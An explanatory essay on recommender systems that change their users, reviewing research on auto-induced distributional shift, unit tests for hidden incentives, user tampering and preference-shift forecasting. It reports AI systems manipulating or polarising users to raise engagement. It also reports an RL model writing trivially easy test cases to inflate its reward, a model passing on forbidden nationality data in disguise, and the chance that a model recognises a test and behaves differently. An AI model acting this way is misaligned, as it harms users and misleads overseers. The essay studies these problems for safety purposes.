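# Detecting systems that change their users: what shifts in user behaviour can reveal

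## What does it mean for a system to move its users instead of serving them?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video on a streaming site, or the stories on a news page. People rely on these systems because there is far more to read and watch than anyone could sift through. Operators train and grade the systems on data from the same people who use them. A news site, for example, records which headlines its readers click, trains a model on that record, and uses the model to arrange the next day's headlines.

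Suppose the operator grades the recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that the grade can improve in two ways. The model can get better at predicting the readers the site already has, or what the site shows those readers can make them easier to predict. Someone who has come to click only on stories about one politician is easier to predict than someone who clicks on a bit of everything, and someone who has given up on the site no longer counts against the model. Krueger and colleagues regard changing the readers as a form of cheating in this case, because the operator wanted the model to predict its readers better, not to change them.

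Real platforms grade their systems on more than accuracy, but they still rely mainly on predictions of this kind. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual sequence. The platform removes items that break its rules. A fast filter then cuts the remaining pool, which may contain billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate, and a last pass rearranges the list, for instance to vary its topics and sources. The score mostly reflects predicted engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified formula that gives the predicted probability of a like a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, and gives the probability that the item is clickbait a weight of minus 10.

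Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. The code that the social network X announced in January 2026 does the same, according to *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), from the trade outlet PPC Land. Engagement is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for an item's value to the person looking at it, and the two can differ. People reply to posts because they are angry and watch addictive videos out of temptation, as Milli, Belli and Hardt note in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020).

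A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to show a user, given what it knows about them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) write the policy as a function that takes the lists a user has seen and her choices from them, and returns the next list. They argue that by choosing a policy, an operator also chooses how to influence users' behaviour, moods and preferences, whether or not anyone intended to influence them.

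### Who the users are and how they respond

The user-response distribution describes how often users of each kind respond in each way to what they see. It is the product of P(x), the share of the audience made up of users of kind x, and P(y|x), the probability that a user of that kind gives response y, such as a click, to a given item.

An invented example shows how each part can raise the score. A model predicts clicks on a news site correctly 90% of the time for the half of readers who are enthusiasts, and 60% of the time for the other half, who are general readers. Its overall accuracy is 75%. If half of the general readers leave, enthusiasts make up two thirds of those who remain, and accuracy rises to 80%, although the model predicts no individual any better than before. If instead everyone stays, but the general readers' habits become regular enough for the model to predict their clicks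 correctly 80% of the time, overall accuracy rises to 85%.

Both are cases of auto-induced distributional shift, a term Krueger and colleagues introduced for a change in a system's input data caused by the system's own behaviour. Data can also shift for other reasons. If engineers train a crash-prediction algorithm in summer and drivers then use it on snowy roads, the input data have shifted because of the weather, so the shift is not auto-induced.

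A covariate shift is a change in P(x), which here means a change in who uses the system. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories. Readers with extreme views like it, and moderates drift away. The recommender's performance can then appear to improve, which leads it to show more of the same. New arrivals find an artificially uniform community and either fit in or leave.

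Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), or how the same users respond to the same content. The example here is the illusory truth effect, in which people who have seen a false news story once are more likely to believe it when they see it again. Krueger and colleagues presume that greater belief in such stories brings greater interest in them, which is plausible, though the experiments they cite measured belief, not clicks. A change in clicks is not concept shift if it comes only from a change in what users are shown. If a site moves football to the top of the page, its readers will click on more football because they see more of it, even if their tastes have not changed.

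A neighbouring field, performative prediction, studies the same feedback under another name. *Performative* here means that a prediction affects the thing it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split the error of a newly deployed model into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + ( Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) )

In this formula, φ is the old model, θ is the new one, D(φ) and D(θ) are the data that people generate when each is running, and Risk is the average error. The left-hand side, PR, is the error the new model makes on the people it has influenced. The first term on the right is its error on people as they are now, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing this error learning. The term in parentheses is the difference made by the change in people, which they call steering. In the case where half of the general readers leave, suppose the new model predicts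 today's readers exactly as well as the old one did. Its error on them is 25% and the term in parentheses is minus 5 percentage points, so the operator sees an error of 20%, and all of the improvement comes from steering. The equation is a tautology, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge, but it shows what an operator would have to estimate to distinguish learning from steering.

### When changing people is the point

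A shift in user behaviour is not necessarily bad. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the collisions do not happen, so the system has changed its own data by making its predictions false. This is what the system is meant to do, but an engineer who graded it on whether the predicted crashes occurred would count every crash it prevented as an error.

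*How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes a harmful counterpart, a hypothetical stress-reduction app that buys predictions of its users' mental health risk from a platform. The platform can lower its prediction error by pushing people it has labelled high-risk into distress. The predictions then come true, but the people are worse off. The difference between a good shift and a bad one is whether the change serves the purpose for which people wanted the system, not whether the predictions were accurate or whether people changed.

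People also change without any influence from software. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that preferences change with age, hunger, scarcity, and a person's own earlier choices, since people often come to value an option more after choosing it. It would therefore be unusual for a reader's tastes to stay the same over five years on a news site.

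### Why a good score can hide the change

Standard engagement metrics measure value by the preferences users have at the moment of measurement. In the model that Carroll and colleagues use to study preference shifts, a user's preferences at time t are a list of numbers, u_t, the item she picks is another list, x_t, and its value to her is the product u_t · x_t. Because u_t can change over time, a system can raise this score by changing her preferences. Suppose a reader's interest in local politics is 0.6 and in celebrity gossip 0.4. At first, the site gets its highest score, 0.6, by showing her politics. If it shows her gossip for long enough to raise that interest to 0.9, the score becomes 0.9. By her original preferences the gossip is still worth 0.4, but no standard metric records that number. Even a system that overwrote her preferences would count as performing well as long as she stayed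 engaged.

Some preferences also lead to more clicks than others. More content may be available for them, or a strong taste for one kind of thing may produce more clicks than a mild taste for many.

Retraining on fresh data does not fix this. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it is the best possible fit to the data its own deployment produces, a situation they compare to an echo chamber. An operator who retrains such a model on new data from its deployment will get the same model back, and will find no evidence in the data that a different one would do better.

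Platforms can detect some bad effects in their metrics by waiting. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users with fewer of its quality checks. The checks against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements had the largest effects. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. A long experiment can therefore catch a policy that gradually puts people off, but activity alone cannot reveal a policy that changes people while keeping them on the platform.

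### Effect, incentive and harm

Three claims about a recommender system can each be true without the others: that it changed its users, that it had an incentive to, and that the change was bad for them. Critics often conflate these claims, but evidence from user behaviour bears on each differently.

The claim about effect is a causal one, that people behave differently from how they would have behaved under another policy. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a measure of such effects. For each action a firm could take, such as deploying a new model, the measure takes the distance between each user's current data and what that data would be after the action, then averages it over all users. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages. An investigator can put a lower bound on it without knowing what the firm is trying to maximise or whether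 the firm succeeds. Behaviour is the right kind of evidence for this claim, if there is something to compare it with.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise its reward, or lower its error, in training. Incentive is therefore a property of the training set-up, and identifying one doesn't require attributing wishes to the software. One way to check is to draw a diagram of what influences what and look for a path from the system's choices, through the user's state of mind, to the system's score. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, often over many steps, can create such a path because a recommendation made today can increase next month's reward by changing the user. A myopic system is trained only to improve the next response, so that later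 reward doesn't affect its training.

Users' behaviour is poor evidence of whether a system has an incentive to change them. A system with that incentive may have no visible effect because it is too weak or has too little data to exploit it. Systems can also change users without any incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues observe that even a randomly initialised system could manipulate someone by chance, and simulations have shown myopic recommenders shifting users too. If a reader's clicks narrow, the system may be repeating whatever worked last time, or it may have earned reward for the narrowing itself. To find out which, a researcher has to look at how the operator trained the system, or run the algorithm in a controlled test like those that Krueger and colleagues built.

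The incentive matters mainly because it helps to forecast the effect, which is what reaches people. Krueger and colleagues warn that a seemingly innocuous change to a learning algorithm can expose an incentive that the old version did not act on, even if the performance metric stays the same. Carroll and colleagues add that staff who repeatedly retrain and tune a short-sighted system, and keep the versions that make the most money, may select for long-term influence without writing it down as a goal.

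Calling a change harmful requires a value judgement, and behavioural evidence is weakest on this question. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is useful because it changes what students believe and can do, and a person might ask a recommender to get her more interested in mathematics. A click also doesn't show what someone thinks of her own clicking. Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping at another for twelve seconds. He might enjoy such videos, or he might have found this one merely eye-catching, consider the whole genre a waste of time, or be hate-watching. He might not have been watching at all, because his spouse had started talking to him. The log would be identical in every case. Brown takes the underlying point from the economist Amartya Sen: nobody can tell by watching a smoker light up whether he is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another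 pack.

Still, some behaviour reveals more about what users want than a click does. Brown cites an experiment in which 78% of participants set binding limits on their own screen time and kept them through the final weeks, though nobody paid them to. These limits are evidence about their use overall, however, and do not show which recommendation, if any, was to blame for the use they wanted to limit.

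### Three signs in behaviour

If a system does gain by changing its users, three patterns are natural places to look.

One shift is narrowing, where a person's consumption covers fewer topics, sources or genres than it used to, which makes them easier to predict. An innocent explanation is that they have found out what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues that people often need experience to learn what they value, and someone who has tried opera and hated it has good reason to skip it. But the paper adds that a provider that controls what people try can also keep them from learning what they value.

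Users' tastes may also become more similar across the whole population. Shmueli and Tafti show that pushing users towards their predicted behaviour can make them more alike as well as more predictable. But tastes converged long before feeds existed, because people copy one another and live through the same events.

The last pattern is compulsive return, in which people keep coming back, have trouble controlling the habit, and continue even though it harms them. A platform paid per view can profit from this. But in a log of visits, compulsive return may look much like ordinary need. For example, someone might open a news app thirty times as a hurricane approaches because they want to know where the storm is.

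## Can an algorithm be tested for a tendency to change its users?

Users' behaviour cannot establish whether a system has an incentive to change them, so Krueger and colleagues looked for the incentive in the learning algorithm. They built two small artificial environments in which an algorithm can improve its score by changing its own future data, and checked whether it learned to do so. They call these checks unit tests, the software term for tests of one small piece of a program.

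An incentive is *present*, in their terms, if the behaviour would improve the score. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* from a learner that would not. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it ends up behaving that way. On a news site, an incentive to drive readers away is present whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. It stays hidden from an algorithm whose training never connects today's headlines with who visits next week. A learner to which it is revealed still may not pursue it, because predicting which headlines repel people is too hard or because another strategy scores better. Engineers routinely hide incentives. For example, they keep test data out of training so that a model can't improve its score by memorising the answers.

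A recommender may drive nobody away because the incentive was hidden from it, or because it did not pursue an incentive that was revealed. To avoid this ambiguity, Krueger and colleagues made their environments so simple that a learner could be expected to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Accepting a loss now for an easier task later

In the prediction test, the learner guesses two numbers each round, y₁ and y₂, and its loss is the squared error. There are no inputs to learn from. y₂ always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. y₁ also has mean 0, but its variance is either σ² or zero, depending on a state that the learner does not observe. The best guess for the current round is 0 for both numbers. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for y₂, the variance of y₁ is zero in the next round.

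A guess just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on y₂ from 1 to about 1.25, but it also makes y₁ exactly 0 in the next round, so the learner can predict it perfectly. If σ² is 1, a learner that always guesses 0 for both numbers has an expected loss of 2 per round. One that keeps guessing just above 0.5 for y₂ has an expected loss of about 2.25 in the first round and about 1.25 in every later one. This strategy lowers the loss in the long run whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

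The intended solution is to guess 0 for both, and a learner fails to the extent that it guesses above 0.5 for y₂. Such a guess represents a recommendation that suits a reader less well today but makes her easier to predict tomorrow. Ordinary training should avoid it, because gradient descent, the standard method, adjusts each guess to reduce the error in the current round, which always pulls the guess for y₂ back towards 0.

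### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The other test uses reinforcement learning. In each round the learner chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on that choice and on its own choice in the round before:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did in the last round, defecting gives it 1/2 point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 point to its reward in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages minus 1/2.

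The discount factor is the weight that training gives to later rewards. When it is zero, only the current reward counts. The previous choice is already fixed, so the learner can only choose within a row, and it should defect to pass the test. A learner that mostly cooperates fails because it is giving up current reward to improve its later situation, which a myopic learner is not meant to do.

### Why an outer loop can reveal the incentive

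Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that trains many learners in parallel. After every T training steps, an outer loop scores all the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but learners now often failed. Failures were more common when T was small, which gives the outer loop more chances to select, and when populations were large, which makes them more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying.

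The inner learner responds to the effect of its latest action on its latest reward. The outer loop copies any learner with a good score, including one that scored well because it made its own task easier a few steps earlier. *Joint Scoring Rules*, a 2024 paper on prediction systems, raises the similar possibility that a predictor could come to influence outcomes if its developers use a process other than gradient-based updating.

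The outer loop doesn't need a longer time horizon to make learners fail. They failed even when T was 1, so that the outer loop selected among them at every step using only that step's reward. An example adapted from Krueger and colleagues shows how this can happen. Five learners all cooperate and earn 0 each, until one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. The copy also earns 1/2 in its first round, because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector now earns minus 1/2. A round later both defectors earn minus 1/2 while the cooperators still earn 0, and the outer loop starts replacing the defectors.

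Selection at a single step can favour cooperation because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. Krueger and colleagues suspected that both this correlation and the longer horizon contributed to cooperation, and ran a control experiment for each. To test the effect of the horizon alone, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval. Learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

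To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If the previous choice were equally likely to be either action, the estimates would settle at 0 for defecting and minus 1/2 for cooperating, and the learner would defect. But because the learner usually takes its preferred action, it tends to repeat itself. Its estimates then give extra weight to cooperation after cooperation, which has a reward of 0, and defection after defection, which has a reward of minus 1/2. The two estimates can end up almost equal, and cooperation persists even though the discount factor is zero.

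In three of five runs, Q-learning went on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Of the full set of 30 runs, 10 failed. The failures needed a favourable start. Krueger and colleagues fixed the initial state as "cooperated last round" and gave the learner one artificial memory of defection going badly. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect. The experiment shows that an apparently myopic algorithm can fail, but the one-in-three rate is weak evidence of how often Q-learning would fail elsewhere. Testers also need many runs, because if a third of runs fail, five runs will all pass about 13% of the time.

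### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates moves on before the benefit arrives, so the extra point goes to the next learner in that copy. Since this raises a competitor's score, the outer loop no longer favours cooperation.

Context swapping brought failures in both unit tests down to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and selection at every step, cooperation still reached 20%. Context swapping also prevented every Q-learning run from settling on cooperation.

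### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article to see whether the unit tests are informative about recommenders. At each step the simulation draws a reader, with more loyal types appearing more often. A small neural network predicts what she will click and chooses the top article. Her type then becomes more loyal to the site in proportion to its interest in that article, and its interest in that kind of article always grows. The simulation therefore includes both covariate shift and concept shift.

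They ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, which here selected for accuracy every ten steps. They measured concept shift with cosine distance, which is 0 if a reader type's mix of interests is unchanged and approaches 1 as the old and new interests cease to overlap. They measured covariate shift with KL divergence, the sum over reader types of p log(p/q), where q is a type's original share of the audience and p is its current share. KL divergence is 0 if the shares have not changed, and log 10, or about 2.3, if ten equally common types dwindle to one.

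With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner. Readers' interests also drifted earlier, faster and further, and the audience changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

A more accurate recommender might shift readers more because it is better at finding what they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. Learners selected by the outer loop caused more shift than ordinary learners only once accuracy passed 60%, and caused less below that. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The comparison is slightly imperfect because accuracy is partly a result of the shift, since a site with one type of reader left is easier to predict.

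The pattern held as long as the reader types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

Context swapping had no significant effect on the shift here when combined with population-based training, and it mainly slowed learning in the ordinary recommenders. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment, because the copies of the audience drift apart and a learner moved to a new copy may need to behave differently. A training set-up with context swapping passed the unit tests and then shifted simulated readers about as much as one without it, so passing the tests does not guarantee that a system won't change its users.

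### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) point out that platforms do not usually build recommenders through population-based training of small networks. They studied reinforcement learning, which some large platforms do use. They define user tampering as a recommender changing a user's opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement.

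Kasirzadeh and Evans start from a causal diagram. In a simple version, a recommendation A changes the recorded state S, a history of what the system showed and what the user clicked, and S determines the reward R. They then give the example of two invented students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable, θ, for the interests that the system does not observe.

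Adding θ creates a new path to reward:

A(x) → θ(x+1) → S(x+2) → R(x+1)

A recommendation at step x changes the user's interests, her changed interests affect how she responds to the next recommendation, and her response produces the system's reward. User tampering is *learnable* if the system could get more reward by changing her interests. The system *exploits* user tampering if its policy differs, in at least one state, from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests. In a simulation, a tester could check for exploitation by training the system once with that effect and once without it, then comparing the two policies.

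Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, each of whom received 30 recommendations from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. The simulation made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles each time they saw one from the other side, because earlier research had found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation. These click probabilities could not go above 75%.

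For left-wing users, the Q-learning system learned a three-phase strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what the user liked. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the user was now much keener on. For right-wing users, it showed mostly left-wing articles first and then mostly right-wing ones. The system followed the centrist user's existing interests, which its recommendations could not change. It also used the three-phase strategy on partisan users who were not included in its training.

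A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking a left-wing one by 1.1, a figure invented for this example. Showing seven right-wing articles loses about two expected clicks but raises that chance from 40% to the 75% limit. Over 15 further recommendations, the higher chance adds about five clicks.

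Tampering seems to have brought only a modest advantage in the actual simulation. A crude comparison policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this concerning because the system kept converging on tampering when a safer policy was nearly as good. But the comparison policy also polarised the user, since about three of its ten random recommendations would have come from the opposing side.

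### What a pass or a fail can show

Each of these environments has influence built in. A rule in the prediction test makes future data easier to predict, and the two recommender simulations specify how reading an article changes a person. A failure therefore shows that a learning algorithm can find and use influence where it exists. The tests do not measure whether, or how much, real readers can be influenced that way.

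Passing the tests is even weaker evidence that users will not change. The ordinary learners passed both unit tests but still shifted readers' interests on the simulated news site, because readers grew more interested in whatever topped the page. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) reviews models in which echo chambers arise from the feedback loop between a recommender and its users, and Carroll and colleagues have compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders directly. Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences does not give it an incentive to preserve them. Krueger and colleagues think this is often for the best, since people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

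The tests are most useful for comparing training set-ups. If a system that used to pass begins to fail after an engineer adds an outer loop, the change has revealed an incentive, and she can learn this before any user is involved.

### Newer systems with outer loops

Later work has tested short-horizon training on language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train a model only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful each step will be later. They prove that this removes the incentive, created by ordinary reinforcement learning, to control later states and rewards. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivially easy test cases, so its measured reward was high but its code did badly on independent tests. Short-horizon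 training produced better code, with lower measured reward.

The protection failed when information about outcomes returned by another route. In a task about loan applications, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome a frozen copy of the model achieved when it finished the task. The model again passed on applicants' nationality in disguised form, which the task forbade. As with population-based training, limiting the learner's horizon was not enough while another part of the process rewarded later results. The method also does not prevent tricks that increase reward within a single step, such as flattery.

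Large platforms now run outer loops on live recommenders. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents at YouTube that propose changes to a ranking model, including to the definition of its reward. One agent screens the proposals using quick proxy measures. Another chooses which to test on real users and judges them by business metrics that take days or weeks to arrive. Several of these changes have gone into production. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that adjusts a live video recommender every three days to raise engagement, using the measured effects of its earlier adjustments. *RecHarness* (2026) lists several more systems that use agents to improve recommenders in a closed loop.

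These papers don't show that any of the systems tampered with users. Their outer loops also differ from population-based training, which copies a successful learner's parameters directly. YouTube's agents choose among designs that are then trained separately, so the selection is probably less direct. But the outer loops at both companies select changes using results measured after users have reacted, which is the condition under which hidden incentives appeared in the unit tests. Testing the ranking model alone would miss this, so the test would also have to include the agent, its memory of past experiments and the metrics it works towards.

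*Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, by one of the unit tests' creators, discusses a further problem with putting a language model through the prisoner's dilemma. The test was designed for learning algorithms, but a language model is already trained, so the tester has to convey the goal somehow. If she states the goal in a prompt and the model cooperates, it may only be imitating its training text, and a different wording might give a different result. Training the model further inside the test, with a discount factor of zero, would give clearer evidence. Even then, a capable model might recognise the test, since the 2020 paper is probably in its training data, and behave differently.

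## Can the changes a recommender would cause be predicted before release?

In a unit test, the tester decides how the environment reacts, but to forecast a new policy's effect on actual readers, an operator needs to know how readers change in response to what they see. Carroll and colleagues propose learning this from the platform's existing logs. The operator trains a model of users on those logs, runs the candidate policy on the model, and looks at where the simulated users' preferences end up.

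### Inferring preferences from choices

A log contains the lists a user saw, which Carroll and colleagues call slates, and the item she picked from each. It does not contain her preferences, u_t, so the method needs a choice model, a rule that connects preferences to picks. Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit model from economics:

P(she picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β x · u_t)

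Here x · u_t is the item's value to her, and β sets how consistently she picks what she values. Suppose the reader whose interest is 0.6 in local politics and 0.4 in celebrity gossip sees a page split evenly between the two. She picks politics 55% of the time if β is 1 and 69% of the time if β is 4.

A neural network then uses a user's slates and choices so far to estimate a probability distribution over her preferences at the next step. The choice model combines this distribution with the next slate to predict her next pick, and training adjusts the network until the predictions match what users actually picked. The training data doesn't include anyone's true preferences, but the network can still learn how they change. For example, if readers who have seen a lot of gossip go on to pick more of it than the mix on the page would explain, the network can only predict this by raising its estimate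 of their interest in gossip.

To forecast the effects of a policy that nobody has used, the operator starts from a real user's history. The new policy produces a slate, the model gives the probability of each choice, and the program draws one choice according to those probabilities. It adds the slate and the choice to the history and repeats the process. The forecast is the average of many runs.

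Logged users have already spent time with the old policy, though, and if it has pushed them to an extreme, a forecast that starts from their current preferences will miss that shift. Carroll and colleagues therefore train more networks to infer a user's initial preferences from her later choices and to simulate how those preferences would have developed under another policy from the beginning. These reconstructions were somewhat less accurate than the forward forecasts.

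### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues list some shifts they consider fairly safe and flag a policy for further investigation if it takes users far from those shifts. This avoids having to define a bad shift. The approach is deliberately cautious, and it will also flag harmless changes that nobody thought to list.

A predicted change in preferences can be compared with the user's initial preferences, but Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude, since people change anyway. Their other baseline is natural preference shifts, which are how the user's preferences would develop under a random recommender. The ideal comparison would be with someone who could take in all the available content and choose freely. No such person exists to supply data, but random recommendations at least remove the policy's control over what the user sees.

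The distance between a policy's shifts and the safe ones is

D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe ]

where x_t is the item she picks under the new policy, u_t is her preferences under that policy, and u_t^safe is her preferences at the same moment under the baseline. In words, D measures how much less her choices would have appealed to the person she would otherwise have been. If the news site raises the reader's interest in gossip from 0.4 to 0.9, each gossip story she picks adds 0.5 to her distance from her initial preferences. If a random feed would have raised her interest to 0.6 anyway, each story adds only 0.3 to her distance from the natural shift.

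D is not strictly a distance. It covers only the items she picks, so if she loses her taste for something the policy never shows her, D does not measure the loss. It can also be negative, when her choices fit the baseline preferences better than they fit her current preferences.

An operator can also train a recommender to keep D small by subtracting a multiple of D for each baseline from the engagement score. The result is a weighted sum of three values for every chosen item: its value by the user's current preferences, by her initial ones, and by those she would have had with a random feed. Carroll and colleagues weight the three equally. Kanwal and Tran propose a stricter variant, which caps both the total divergence from a baseline policy and the size of any single step. A cap rules out large shifts that a penalty would allow if engagement were high enough.

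### A test on simulated people

Checking the method requires knowing users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues used simulated users. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. All users start with preferences around 130°. Users with preferences near 270° choose most consistently, so a system can get the most engagement from them. Consistency has a second, lower peak at 80°.

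The simulated users follow a rule adapted from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues. They drift towards tastes they expect to be easy to satisfy, and they expect the next feed to look like whatever was most common in the last one, so a feed full of one kind of content draws them towards it.

The network was not given this rule. It was trained on 7,500 trajectories of ten choices each, with another 2,500 held back for checking. It predicted held-out users' preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the rule. It also reproduced the drift of 1,000 users under a random recommender, although none of the policies that generated the training data was purely random.

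Carroll and colleagues then trained recommenders directly on the simulated users and scored them with the users' true preferences. The scores are totals per trajectory, averaged over 1,000 trajectories:

| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
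| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system, trained by reinforcement learning, got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by moving users towards 270°. Judged by the tastes users started with, the items they chose had roughly zero value overall (−0.08). The random-feed score is even lower because a random feed would have moved users towards 80°, almost the opposite direction. An operator who tracked only engagement (the first column) would have picked the long-horizon system. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but less far.

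With the penalty, the long-horizon system's engagement fell to 5.28, while the value of users' choices, judged by their initial preferences, rose to 6.21. Users' choices suited their original tastes slightly better than their current ones, so D from the initial preferences was negative. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. Engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon system, but only about 8% lower than with the myopic one. The comparison with the myopic system is closer to most platforms' position, since most deployed recommenders optimise engagement myopically, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

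The penalised system was trained on the sum of the three columns, so we would expect it to have the highest sum. The harder test is whether the method works without access to the true users, because no platform could safely train a manipulative system on real people. When Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised system on the learned model instead, it did nearly as well with the true users, scoring 5.48 on engagement and 5.61 by initial preferences.

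The learned model was less good at measuring how bad a policy was. For the unpenalised long-horizon system in the table, it estimated the value by initial preferences at 1.28 instead of −0.08, and the value by random-feed preferences at 2.05 instead of −1.09. It still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, which is the result Carroll and colleagues emphasise, but an operator assessing a single candidate would have seen a much milder shift than the real one. Carroll and colleagues warn that forecasts can suffer when a new policy takes users far from anything in the training data, and the policies that change people most are likely to do this.

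### What the forecast assumes

The method requires the choice model to be known in advance. Carroll and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is close to unavoidable, and that earlier work on preference shifts assumed far more, namely the whole process by which preferences change. They also tested the method with incorrect values of β, a parameter of the choice model. Its predictions stayed close to those of the exact calculation, though larger errors in β made them worse. A wrong choice model also predicted users' picks less well. Since picks are observable, an operator could choose among candidate models by comparing how well they predict picks.

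That check is limited because different preferences can produce identical choices. In the logit formula, only the product of β and the preferences matters, so a reader with mild tastes who chooses consistently looks just like one with strong tastes who chooses carelessly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and report that it did not hurt their results. However, their simulation removes this particular ambiguity by giving every preference the same strength and varying only its direction, whereas real tastes also differ in strength.

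Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they also designed the environment to reward manipulation. The table therefore shows that the method can detect a manipulative recommender, but not how common such recommenders are. Simulated users must also pick an item from every slate. They cannot leave, so the experiment covers concept shift but not covariate shift. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding a "none of these" option to each slate.

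Finally, a random feed still draws on the platform's catalogue, so it differs from having no feed at all. If 70% of a site's stories are celebrity gossip, a random selection will be mostly gossip, and readers who adapt to what they see will drift towards it. The method would then classify that drift as natural. This problem did not arise in the simulation because the catalogue was spread evenly round the circle.

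Data on random feeds are also scarce. In the simulation, about 40% of the training slates were exactly what the random recommender would have shown, but a commercial platform has little reason to show people random content. KuaiRand, a public set of short-video logs that *When Category Means Move* (2026) uses for an audit, is a partial exception because the platform inserted random videos into ordinary feeds. Researchers can use such logs to study how people respond to a randomly chosen video, but not what they would come to like after months of seeing only random videos.

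### Learned preferences at Netflix

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fits a model with much the same structure to 35 days of viewing by about two million Netflix users in the United States. A network estimates each person's current preferences from their viewing history, and a logit choice model uses those preferences to calculate the probability that the person watches each of roughly 7,000 titles, or nothing. The choice model gives a title a bonus if Netflix recommends it. Netflix's recommender introduces some random variation in order to learn, and the researchers use this variation to separate the bonus from the viewer's own taste.

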